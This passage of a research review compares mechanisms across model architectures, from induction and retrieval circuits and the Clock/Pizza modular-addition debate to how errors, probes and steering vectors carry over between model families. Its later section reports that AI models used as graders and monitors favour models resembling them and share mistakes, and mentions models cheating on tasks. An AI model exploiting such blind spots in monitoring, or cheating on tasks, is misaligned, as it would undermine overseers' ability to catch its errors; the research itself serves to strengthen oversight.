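Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Pythia implement the same induction algorithm. Both join a token to its predecessor, store the pair, and, when the earlier token repeats, use it to retrieve what followed it before. But Pythia, a transformer, does this with two attention heads in different layers, while Mamba uses a convolution and a state in one layer and stores the pair a token late. The algorithms therefore match only at a coarse level of description.

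Arora and colleagues first report that Mamba does not solve the task by induction, because restoring the activation at the value has no effect. Later in the same paper, after finding the convolution's role, they say that Mamba does use induction, under a broader definition that requires only that a model associate the key with the value and then retrieve the value.

### Retrieval in larger models

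In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) compared retrieval in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which a model must give the letter of the right option. One can write an SSM's updates as weights from earlier tokens to later ones, so the paper calls the parts that apply these weights heads, as in a transformer.

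The researchers found that a transformer and two SSMs all used a mechanism called gather-and-aggregate. In a multiple-choice prompt, a gather head collects the contents of each option, including its letter, at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt picks out the line break of the correct option and retrieves the letter.

They tested this by removing heads. In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, disabling one gather head or one aggregate head lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, which is chance level, but left general-knowledge scores unchanged. In the last two layers of each shortened model, they also removed all heads except the gather and aggregate heads, and let those attend only where the proposed mechanism required. They report that all three models kept their MMLU accuracy.

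The SSMs implement the mechanism less sharply, which fits the limits their fixed-size state puts on retrieval. Llama kept 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Llamba, the other SSM, needed two to keep 95%, but it is weak evidence of convergence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba was trained independently, and its gather and aggregate heads also lie near the middle of the network, in layers 35 and 36 of 64, compared with 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama.

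Bick and colleagues then moved parts of Llama into a version of Llamba in which they had trained each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer. This version initially scored only 33% on MMLU. Replacing its layer 17 with Llama's original raised the score to 50%, and replacing only a single aggregate head in that layer raised it from 33% to 44%. Replacing most other layers had little effect or lowered the score. In Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and SSM layers, disabling nine attention heads lowered MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%, so attention evidently did most of the aggregating. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses such removal tests to help design new hybrids.

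Bick and colleagues see a conflict between their findings and those of Arora and colleagues, who reported that SSMs retrieve directly. They attribute the conflict to the small models and artificial tasks that Arora and colleagues used. The conflict is also partly due to different levels of description, since "gather, then aggregate" doesn't specify which component does the gathering.

### Circuits in different model families

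Two models can have similar attention patterns but differ in how much their behavior depends on the heads that produce them. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small transformers had heads with strong induction patterns, scoring 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected for a random head. Disabling the strongest head in each model clearly impaired copying in three OPT and Pythia models but had little effect in the GPT-2 models, which may have other components that can take over.

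*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied the same search to Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model has about a billion active parameters. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, Xu identified groups of heads by their attention patterns and disabled each group. Name-mover heads attend to the right name, while S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and apparently suppress it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

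| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers usually did much less harm, although for OLMo's name-movers the difference was within the noise. Xu concludes that the method works across models, but the circuit it finds in one does not carry over to the others.

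Xu reports that GPT-2 small gets only 13% of these sentences right, even though researchers first described the circuit for this task in that model, so the prompts or the scoring may be unusual. Xu also tested only one run of each model. The ten Pythia runs that He and colleagues compared needed from one to five heads for the same task, so some of the differences in the table could come from the random seed.

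Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured that baseline in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small transformer configurations and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in a middle one. Adding weight decay made the heads considerably more stable. Bick and colleagues found the retrieval heads in the middle layers, so a mismatch there is particularly weak evidence that architecture made the difference.

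Sun and Toneva applied their test for shared algorithms to the same task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Agreement averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. On this task, a small Pythia model is a better guide to a large Pythia model than a GPT-2 model is, but that may not hold in general. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) grouped tasks by how well the circuit for one worked on another, and in five models the groupings did not simply follow family or size.

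### How finely to describe a circuit

Circuits can also differ within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on variants of one task, such as different wording or subject matter. Of all the connections that appeared in either of two such circuits, an average of 30% to 66% appeared in both. Comparing architectures using slightly different prompts for each would show differences of this size even if the models were identical.

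Other parts appear in almost every circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for all six tasks it tested. One was an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to a fixed, uninformative token. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found heads needed for nearly every task, and they were in similar early positions in Llama and Qwen models. Because these heads are so general, two circuits that share only them give no evidence of solving the task in the same way.

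Even a complete search may leave more than one explanation of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

Sun and Toneva describe the two extremes of how detailed a description of a model's mechanism can be. If the description has only one step, from input to output, all models with the same outputs have the same mechanism. If it specifies every weight, only identical networks do. Useful descriptions lie in between, and researchers have to choose one before they compare the models.

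The experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how a forecast could do that. Suppose we forecast that restoring the activation at the value after the first layer will recover at least 90% of the original performance. The transformer and Based pass, and Mamba fails. If we instead forecast that some position between the key and the final query will hold the key's information before the model retrieves the answer, all three pass. Both forecasts are testable, but only the broader one has much support outside small models, and that support is mainly for retrieval. Researchers have compared few other circuits between transformers and SSMs.

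## A complete forecast worked through: modular addition

Addition modulo 59 is a small enough task that we can follow one forecast through every stage: fixing the conditions, choosing a criterion, predicting, training, measuring and scoring. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 = 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. There are only 3,481 possible questions. Researchers know in detail how two algorithms answer them, but disagree about whether different architectures learn different algorithms. Nobody registered a forecast before training these networks, but we can reconstruct one from their designs.

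### The conditions

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers. Both turn each number into an embedding of 128 values and combine the two embeddings with four attention heads. The result passes through 512 ReLU units, which produce a score, or logit, for each of the 59 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

The two designs differ only in how they set the attention weights. One computes them from the two numbers, as an ordinary transformer does. The other fixes every weight at 1, so both numbers always get equal weight.

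The other training conditions are the same for both. Each run trains on a random 80% of the pairs for 20,000 passes, using the AdamW optimiser with strong weight decay. Most runs answered every validation question correctly, and Zhong and colleagues kept only those. The forecast therefore concerns successful runs, and any two of them agree on the validation answers because they were selected for being correct. A useful criterion has to be based on the networks' internal workings, which requires knowing what the two algorithms do.

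### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms place the number a on a circle at the angle

θ_a = 2πka/59

where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6° apart. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 40 + 30 with k = 1, the angles are about 244° and 183°, which add up to 427°. That is one full turn plus 67°, the position of 11. A network has no direct access to angles, only to coordinates, so it needs the identity

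cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. Both multiply a value from one input by a value from the other. The logit for a candidate answer c is then

Clock logit = cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line halfway between 244° and 183°, so doubling its direction gives 427° again. The network can double the direction without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in the earlier |x| example.

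The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and this distance scales the logit:

Pizza logit = |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

For 40 + 30, the first factor is 0.86. For 50 + 20, which also gives 11, it is 0.03, because 50 and 20 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre. Every candidate then has a logit near 0, and a little noise can produce the wrong answer. The Clock logit for 11 is 1 in both cases.

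Extra circles help with this weakness. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined had its main circles at k = 17, 3 and 44, where the factors for 50 + 20 are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle left in its embeddings.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the ReLU units double the direction so precisely. Each unit responds most strongly to a different direction, and its contribution is like one thin rectangle under a curve. The total area under the curve is proportional to the Clock logit. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles' total area came within 3% to 5% of the exact area.

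### What the designs suggest

Constant attention passes each embedding through fixed weights and adds the results, so it cannot multiply one input by the other, but the ReLU units that follow can easily produce absolute values. This suggests the model will learn the Pizza algorithm. Learned attention computes a weight from the tokens and multiplies a token's content by it, which suggests the model will learn the Clock algorithm.

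Neither architecture is limited to one algorithm, since learned attention can learn constant weights and enough ReLU units can approximate a product. The forecast therefore depends on inductive bias, meaning which algorithm each architecture tends to learn. A forecaster might give, say, a 10% chance that a constant-attention run and a learned-attention run will share a mechanism.

### The first measurements

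Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One is gradient symmetry, which compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine between the two responses, so 100% means they always point the same way. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, and vice versa.

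Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is

(average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

where the spread is the standard deviation. In a pure Pizza with one circle, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the ratio is 0. A ratio near 1 means that the difference between the inputs explains almost nothing.

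| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The forecast was right about both networks on these measures. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

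A fit of 75% does little to support the Clock, because its formula overlaps with the Pizza's. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the terms of either algorithm explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the other. The paper uses a better test, which measures how much more variance the Pizza terms explain when added to the Clock terms. In the paper's networks, trained on addition modulo 31, the Pizza terms added at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points in artificial Pizza logits.

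The result also depends on which part of the network one measures. When Yip and colleagues fitted the complete logits of a constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%. The units carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which is strongest for the pairs that the Pizza handles badly. When they counted only the part of each ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. Someone who classified the network by which formula best fit its final logits would have called it a Clock.

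### Varying attention and width

Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two designs, using a fraction α of learned attention weights and 1 − α of constant ones. At a width of 128, runs switched from Pizza to Clock as α rose, with a fairly clear boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

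If so, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with fully learned attention. They trained such networks at a width of 1,024 and, after several attempts, obtained one with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A forecast that mentions attention but not width is therefore incomplete. The time of measurement also matters, because one learned-attention network showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

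Many runs learned neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer runs, which covered a range of widths and values of α, had clearly circular embeddings. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Their main comparison excludes the non-circular runs, so they tested the forecast only on runs that formed circles.

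### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both designs use the same general method. The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

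The theorem doesn't help directly with 59, which is prime, but circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On a circle with frequency k, a ReLU unit is active for a group of nearby answers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each circle groups the answers differently, and only the correct answer fits well on all of them.

They prove that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough by their formula, with 95% probability, for the correct answer's score of 6 to exceed every other score by more than 0.6. Trained networks often use fewer. Most of the 151 constant-attention networks that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five.

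McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers of both kinds and on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which have no attention) with one to four layers. In nearly all of them, a first-layer unit's input was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. Replacing the units with these fitted waves left accuracy at 100% under many training settings, so both a causal test and the fit to the activations support the description.

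However, the plan is broad. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that two programmers can implement with different data structures, and say that Pizza and Clock circuits could both implement it. Finding the plan in both designs therefore doesn't show that they carry out the same steps.

### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim in a paper from December 2025. They write the input to a first-layer unit as

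cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

where the phases φ_L and φ_R set which values of a and b the unit responds to most. All the units with the same frequency form a group, and the geometry of the group's representation depends on how the two phases are related.

If the phases are equal in every unit, the expression becomes

2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2 + φ)

and the whole group holds only two independent numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs, these points fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group holds four numbers, which give the positions of a and b separately. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but not the reverse, because 40 + 30 and 30 + 40 are the same point on the disc and different points on the torus.

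Either geometry can support correct addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the network's width increases.

The Clock predicts a third geometry, in which the points lie on a single circle when they reach the ReLU units because attention has already added the angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' public code and examined one frequency group in each. In both networks, including the supposed Clock, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc, which is the Pizza's geometry. An MLP that adds the two embeddings also had a disc, while an MLP that receives them concatenated had a torus.

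They then trained many more networks (703 of each design, according to the appendix) and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. In a unit with equal phases, that pair has a = b. To compare designs, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical.

| Designs compared | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 |
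| Learned attention and concatenated MLP | 0.17 |
| Constant attention and concatenated MLP | 0.20 |
| Added MLP and concatenated MLP | 0.29 |

The small distance between the two attention designs was still statistically reliable, so the designs are very similar on this measure but not identical.

A separate analysis counted the holes in each representation to distinguish discs (no holes) from circles (one loop) and tori (two loops around a hollow space). Across 100 seeds for each design and depth, the two attention designs mostly had discs in the first layer, then discs or circles in later layers. The concatenated MLPs went straight from a torus to a circle.

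### What the old measurements were picking up

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the 2023 measures, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetry instead of a random 100. The added and concatenated MLPs scored at opposite extremes, and learned-attention networks ranged widely between them. The researchers conclude that the measures mainly detect how far a network's units depart from equal phases. Learned attention makes such departures easier, so networks that use it can score like Clocks while their first-layer representations remain discs.

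This explanation doesn't account for all of the difference. The two attention designs were 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance but 0.78 apart on gradient symmetry, where the two MLPs were 1.35 apart. In the learned-attention networks, a few first-layer units also responded to a wave in a + b, the kind of term that the Clock needs. The paper describes attention here as a weak nonlinearity that does a little of the multiplication, while the ReLU units do most of it. In the abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both designs contain Pizza units in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

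Most plausibly, Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference of degree and mistook it for a difference of kind. But the designs in the newer comparison were trained with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, so architecture was not the only thing that varied. The discs in the two original networks don't have this problem, but they come from just one run of each design. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

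### Scoring the forecast

The forecast gave a 10% chance that the two attention designs would share a mechanism. It can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecast scores 0.01 for each pair that differs and 0.81 for each pair that matches, so its score depends heavily on the criterion for a match.

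| Criterion | Do the two attention designs match? | Forecast that they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Validation answers | Yes, by selection | Not tested |
| Gradient symmetry | Usually not | Mostly right |
| Distance irrelevance | Not in the original pair, but later runs overlap heavily | Right at first, then doubtful |
| Geometry of the first layer | Mostly, as both form discs | Wrong |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder plan | Yes | Wrong |
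| Same set of frequencies | Almost never | Right, but for the wrong reason |

The last row is why the forecast also needs a same-architecture baseline. Frequencies k and 59 − k give the same circle apart from its direction, which leaves 29 distinct frequencies and 23,751 possible sets of four. If each run picks four at random, two runs of the same design will almost never pick the same set. Yip and colleagues did find that the frequencies were spread roughly evenly across runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* traces each unit's frequency to its random starting weights. A mismatch in frequencies between two architectures is therefore not evidence that the difference in architecture caused it.

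### Added or concatenated inputs

The better predictor of first-layer geometry was whether a network adds its two inputs or concatenates them before the first ReLU layer. Both attention designs add them, as does the MLP with the disc.

If a network uses the same embedding table for both inputs and adds the two embeddings, swapping a and b leaves every unit unchanged, so the two phases must be equal. Concatenation gives each input its own weights, so the phases can differ. The attention designs fall between these cases. In Zhong and colleagues' networks, for example, a skip connection adds the second number's embedding once more, so the inputs aren't fully interchangeable even with constant attention.

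An appendix to the 2023 paper already contained relevant evidence. Zhong and colleagues trained MLPs that differed only in whether they added or concatenated the embeddings. The concatenating networks usually had very high distance irrelevance and were less likely to form circles. They also trained an adding network with a separate embedding table for each input. This network could have imitated concatenation by keeping the two inputs in different halves of its 256 dimensions, but it behaved much like the ordinary adding network, so the design favoured one solution without ruling out the other.

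The rule about adding and concatenating doesn't explain why networks form circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) attributes the geometry to the task itself, and contrasts it with the usual theory of classifiers, in which all 59 answers would end up equally far apart. The rule also came after the measurements, so it still needs to be tested by predicting the geometry of a design that nobody has examined. None of these studies trained a state space model on the task.

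### How many runs the test needs

Suppose we forecast that a constant-attention run and a learned-attention run will both have a disc in the first layer, using a numerical cut-off for what counts as a disc. We train 20 networks of each design, pair them off so that no network appears twice, and find that the forecast holds for all 20 pairs. If the true rate at which it holds were p, the chance of this result would be p²⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 0.86, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 86%.

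| Result | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 pairs agree | Above 78% |
| 20 of 20 pairs agree | Above 86% |
| 299 of 299 pairs agree | Above 99% |

Comparing every network of one design with every network of the other would give 400 pairs, but these would not be 400 independent tests, because one unusual network would affect 20 of them. The runs also have to come from the same learning condition. The researcher has to count runs that fail or form no circles, or state beforehand that the forecast excludes them.

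The 703 runs of each design don't provide such a rate, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared whole distributions instead of passing or failing individual pairs. Two distributions can be close even if a minority of runs behave differently. Yip and colleagues needed 11 to 12 minutes per run on one graphics card, so a pass-or-fail test with 40 runs would take about eight hours.

### Why success here may not extend to language models

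A forecast like this would be harder to test on large language models. Few research groups could train one 40 times, and modular addition is unusually easy to analyse. Researchers can test every possible input, the task has an obvious circular structure, and they have formulas for the candidate algorithms. Even so, each side needed different measurements to see what the other had missed, and the share of runs with recognisable circles fell sharply once the networks had more than one layer.

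A language model also learns addition alongside everything else in its training text, and it can reuse parts it learned for other tasks. Language models with different architectures may also differ in tokenizer, data and depth. A rule about how two embeddings enter one ReLU layer is little help in predicting what a model with dozens of layers, each with attention, will learn.

Circles do appear in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that several models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and proposed that the models add with the Clock. Tegmark was also an author of the 2023 paper. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B in its 2026 post *a geometric calculator*. The module uses several circles and computes the sum separately on each one, modulo that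 circle's period.

These findings make circular representations a reasonable guess for another language model, but they don't show that models with different architectures will combine the circles in the same way. The small networks looked like Clocks by some measures and Pizzas by others, so a claim that a language model uses the Clock needs evidence from the layer where the model first combines the two numbers, as well as from the final answer.

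## Which safety findings carry over between model families

Safety researchers usually need to know whether a particular finding about one language model also holds for a model from another family, not whether the two models share a whole algorithm. A family is one developer's line of models, with its own architecture and training recipe. A finding may concern a model's mistakes, such as which questions it gets wrong; its internals, such as a direction in its activations that indicates whether a statement is true; or its propensities, such as how often it cheats on a task it could have done honestly. Findings about propensities are the hardest to carry over, because propensities vary widely even within one family.

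### Correcting agreement for chance

If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models exceed that level. Their score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

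where the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions, and each is right alone on another 10. Both are wrong on the last 10, where they choose the same wrong option 7 times, so they give the same answer to 77 questions. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. They would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, because each question has three wrong options. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%, and CAPA is (0.77 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.34. If the models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.13. Error consistency, an older measure, uses only whether each model was right or wrong, and is 0.38 in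 both cases.

The full version of CAPA uses each model's probabilities instead of its chosen answers. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, so unsure models get low scores even if they are identical. For example, if two copies of a model always assign 60% probability to the right answer and 40% to the only wrong one, their observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Their expected agreement is also 0.52, so their CAPA is 0. A low score between two architectures therefore means little unless each model is also scored against itself or against another training run of the same architecture.

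### Mistakes grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. On two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Better models may also be more confident, which can raise the similarity score, CAPA, by itself, but the trend remained when the researchers compared only the answers the models chose.

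Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% across 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Exceeding the random rate is weak evidence that two models work alike, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and both models could choose the same one for that reason alone.

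On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. By the same fitted formula, two models that are both two standard deviations above the average accuracy agree about 15 points more often than two models of average accuracy. This increase is about as large as the one from sharing both a developer and an architecture.

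The figure for architecture may include the effect of shared weights, since developers often build one model from another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 97% of the time, apparently because one builds on the other. Such links aren't always public. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 made the same choice 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

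Shared mistakes matter for safety because developers use models to grade and monitor other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen's answers as correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama's, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama scored 51%.

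The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not extend to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Does Mamba make different mistakes?

Goel and colleagues say that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. They compared a Falcon3 Mamba model and a Falcon3 transformer with transformers of similar accuracy from two other families. The table gives CAPA for the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for the versions trained to follow instructions.

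| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The researchers point out that the two Falcon models resemble each other despite their different architectures, which suggests that training data and fine-tuning matter more. But the table also gives some support to the view that architecture matters more. In all four comparisons with Llama and Mistral, Falcon's Mamba model scored less than half as high as Falcon's transformer. After instruction tuning, Falcon's transformer even resembled Llama and Mistral more than it resembled the Mamba model from its own family.

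With only one Mamba model of each kind and no second run of any design for comparison, the results are inconclusive. The base models also score so low that uncertainty about the answers could explain much of the pattern. On this evidence, a forecaster should expect a Mamba model to share some mistakes with transformers, but probably fewer than two transformers share with each other.

### Errors in answers and in activations

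A model's activations sometimes reveal that a claim is false even when the model answers that it is true, so two models' activations might share fewer mistakes than their answers do. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this on 15 open models from five families. They asked each model whether certain claims were true and trained linear probes to judge the same claims from its activations.

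The researchers adjusted the answers so that each model called as many claims true as its probe did. On average, 13.3% of false claims were then accepted by both models in a pair, compared with 9.1% accepted by both probes. The probes' mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 against 0.25), so the probes did better because they were more accurate.

A formula separates the two effects. If two models wrongly accept fractions p1 and p2 of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the fraction that both accept is

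p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)) √(p2(1 − p2))

With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. If each probe wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, two probes from one family both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of them, and two from different families both accept 8.2%. Lowering each probe's error rate to 15% within one family would help more than using different families, because both probes would then accept only 6.8%.

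The same figures imply that if the first probe misclassifies a false claim, the second has a 49% chance (9.8 / 20) of misclassifying it too when the two models are from the same family, and a 41% chance when they are from different families, compared with 20% for an average false claim. A list of one model's mistakes is therefore a good place to start testing another model from any family, but more than half of the items may not carry over.

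In the real data, the benefit of choosing a different family was small and inconsistent. With one type of probe, shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, but with the other they were 8.4% within and 8.9% between. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family averages poorly predict the rate for any particular pair. Among pairs of similar size, the difference in correlation was no longer statistically significant.

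Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 5 is less than 8 and that 5 is greater than 8, both must have accepted a false claim. With the same adjustment as before, checking for such contradictions caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

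### Translating a direction from one model to another

Gorbett and colleagues trained a new probe for every model, which requires labelled examples each time. It would be cheaper to train a probe on one model and carry it over to others. The same goes for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A direction in model A means nothing in model B by itself, so researchers run both models on ordinary text and fit an affine map, the kind of connecting layer used in stitching, to predict B's activations from A's:

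h_B ≈ M h_A + b

They also fit a map in the other direction:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

Adding a steering vector v to h_A changes the predicted h_B by Mv, because the constant b cancels out. The vector to add in B is therefore Mv.

A probe works differently, because it turns activations into a score, w · h_A. To use it on B, we translate B's activations into A's and apply the probe there, which gives w · (N h_B + c). Apart from a constant, this equals (Nᵀw) · h_B, so the probe for B is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged.

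Suppose model A's two units hold p and q, while model B's hold 2p and q. The direction (1, 1) serves as both a probe and a steering vector in A. As a steering vector, it becomes (2, 1) in B. As a probe, it becomes (0.5, 1), which gives 0.5 × 2p + q = p + q, the same score as in A. If we used (2, 1) as the probe, the score would be 4p + q, which gives p four times the weight it has in A.

The maps are trained without examples of the concept in question, so a translated direction works only if both models represent the concept along directions that the maps happen to match.

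### Transfer within one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps between models of different sizes from the same family. On average over eight classification tasks, probes they trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia worked about as well on the 160-million-parameter version as probes trained directly on the larger model.

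Steering was less reliable. The researchers computed vectors that make Google's Gemma 2 models respond in another language and transferred them between the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of responses in the target language for six of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
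| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly, but the Czech vector didn't transfer at all. Both models had a Czech vector of their own that worked, so the failure more likely came from the map used to transfer the vectors than from either model lacking the concept. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text, and vectors for languages that were more common in that text tended to transfer better. The French vector transferred from the smaller model worked in the larger model, even though the larger model's own French vector hardly did. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than those for language.

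Researchers also transferred individual features between models. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, but those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, concern meaning, so researchers would have to test each one separately.

### Transfer between three families

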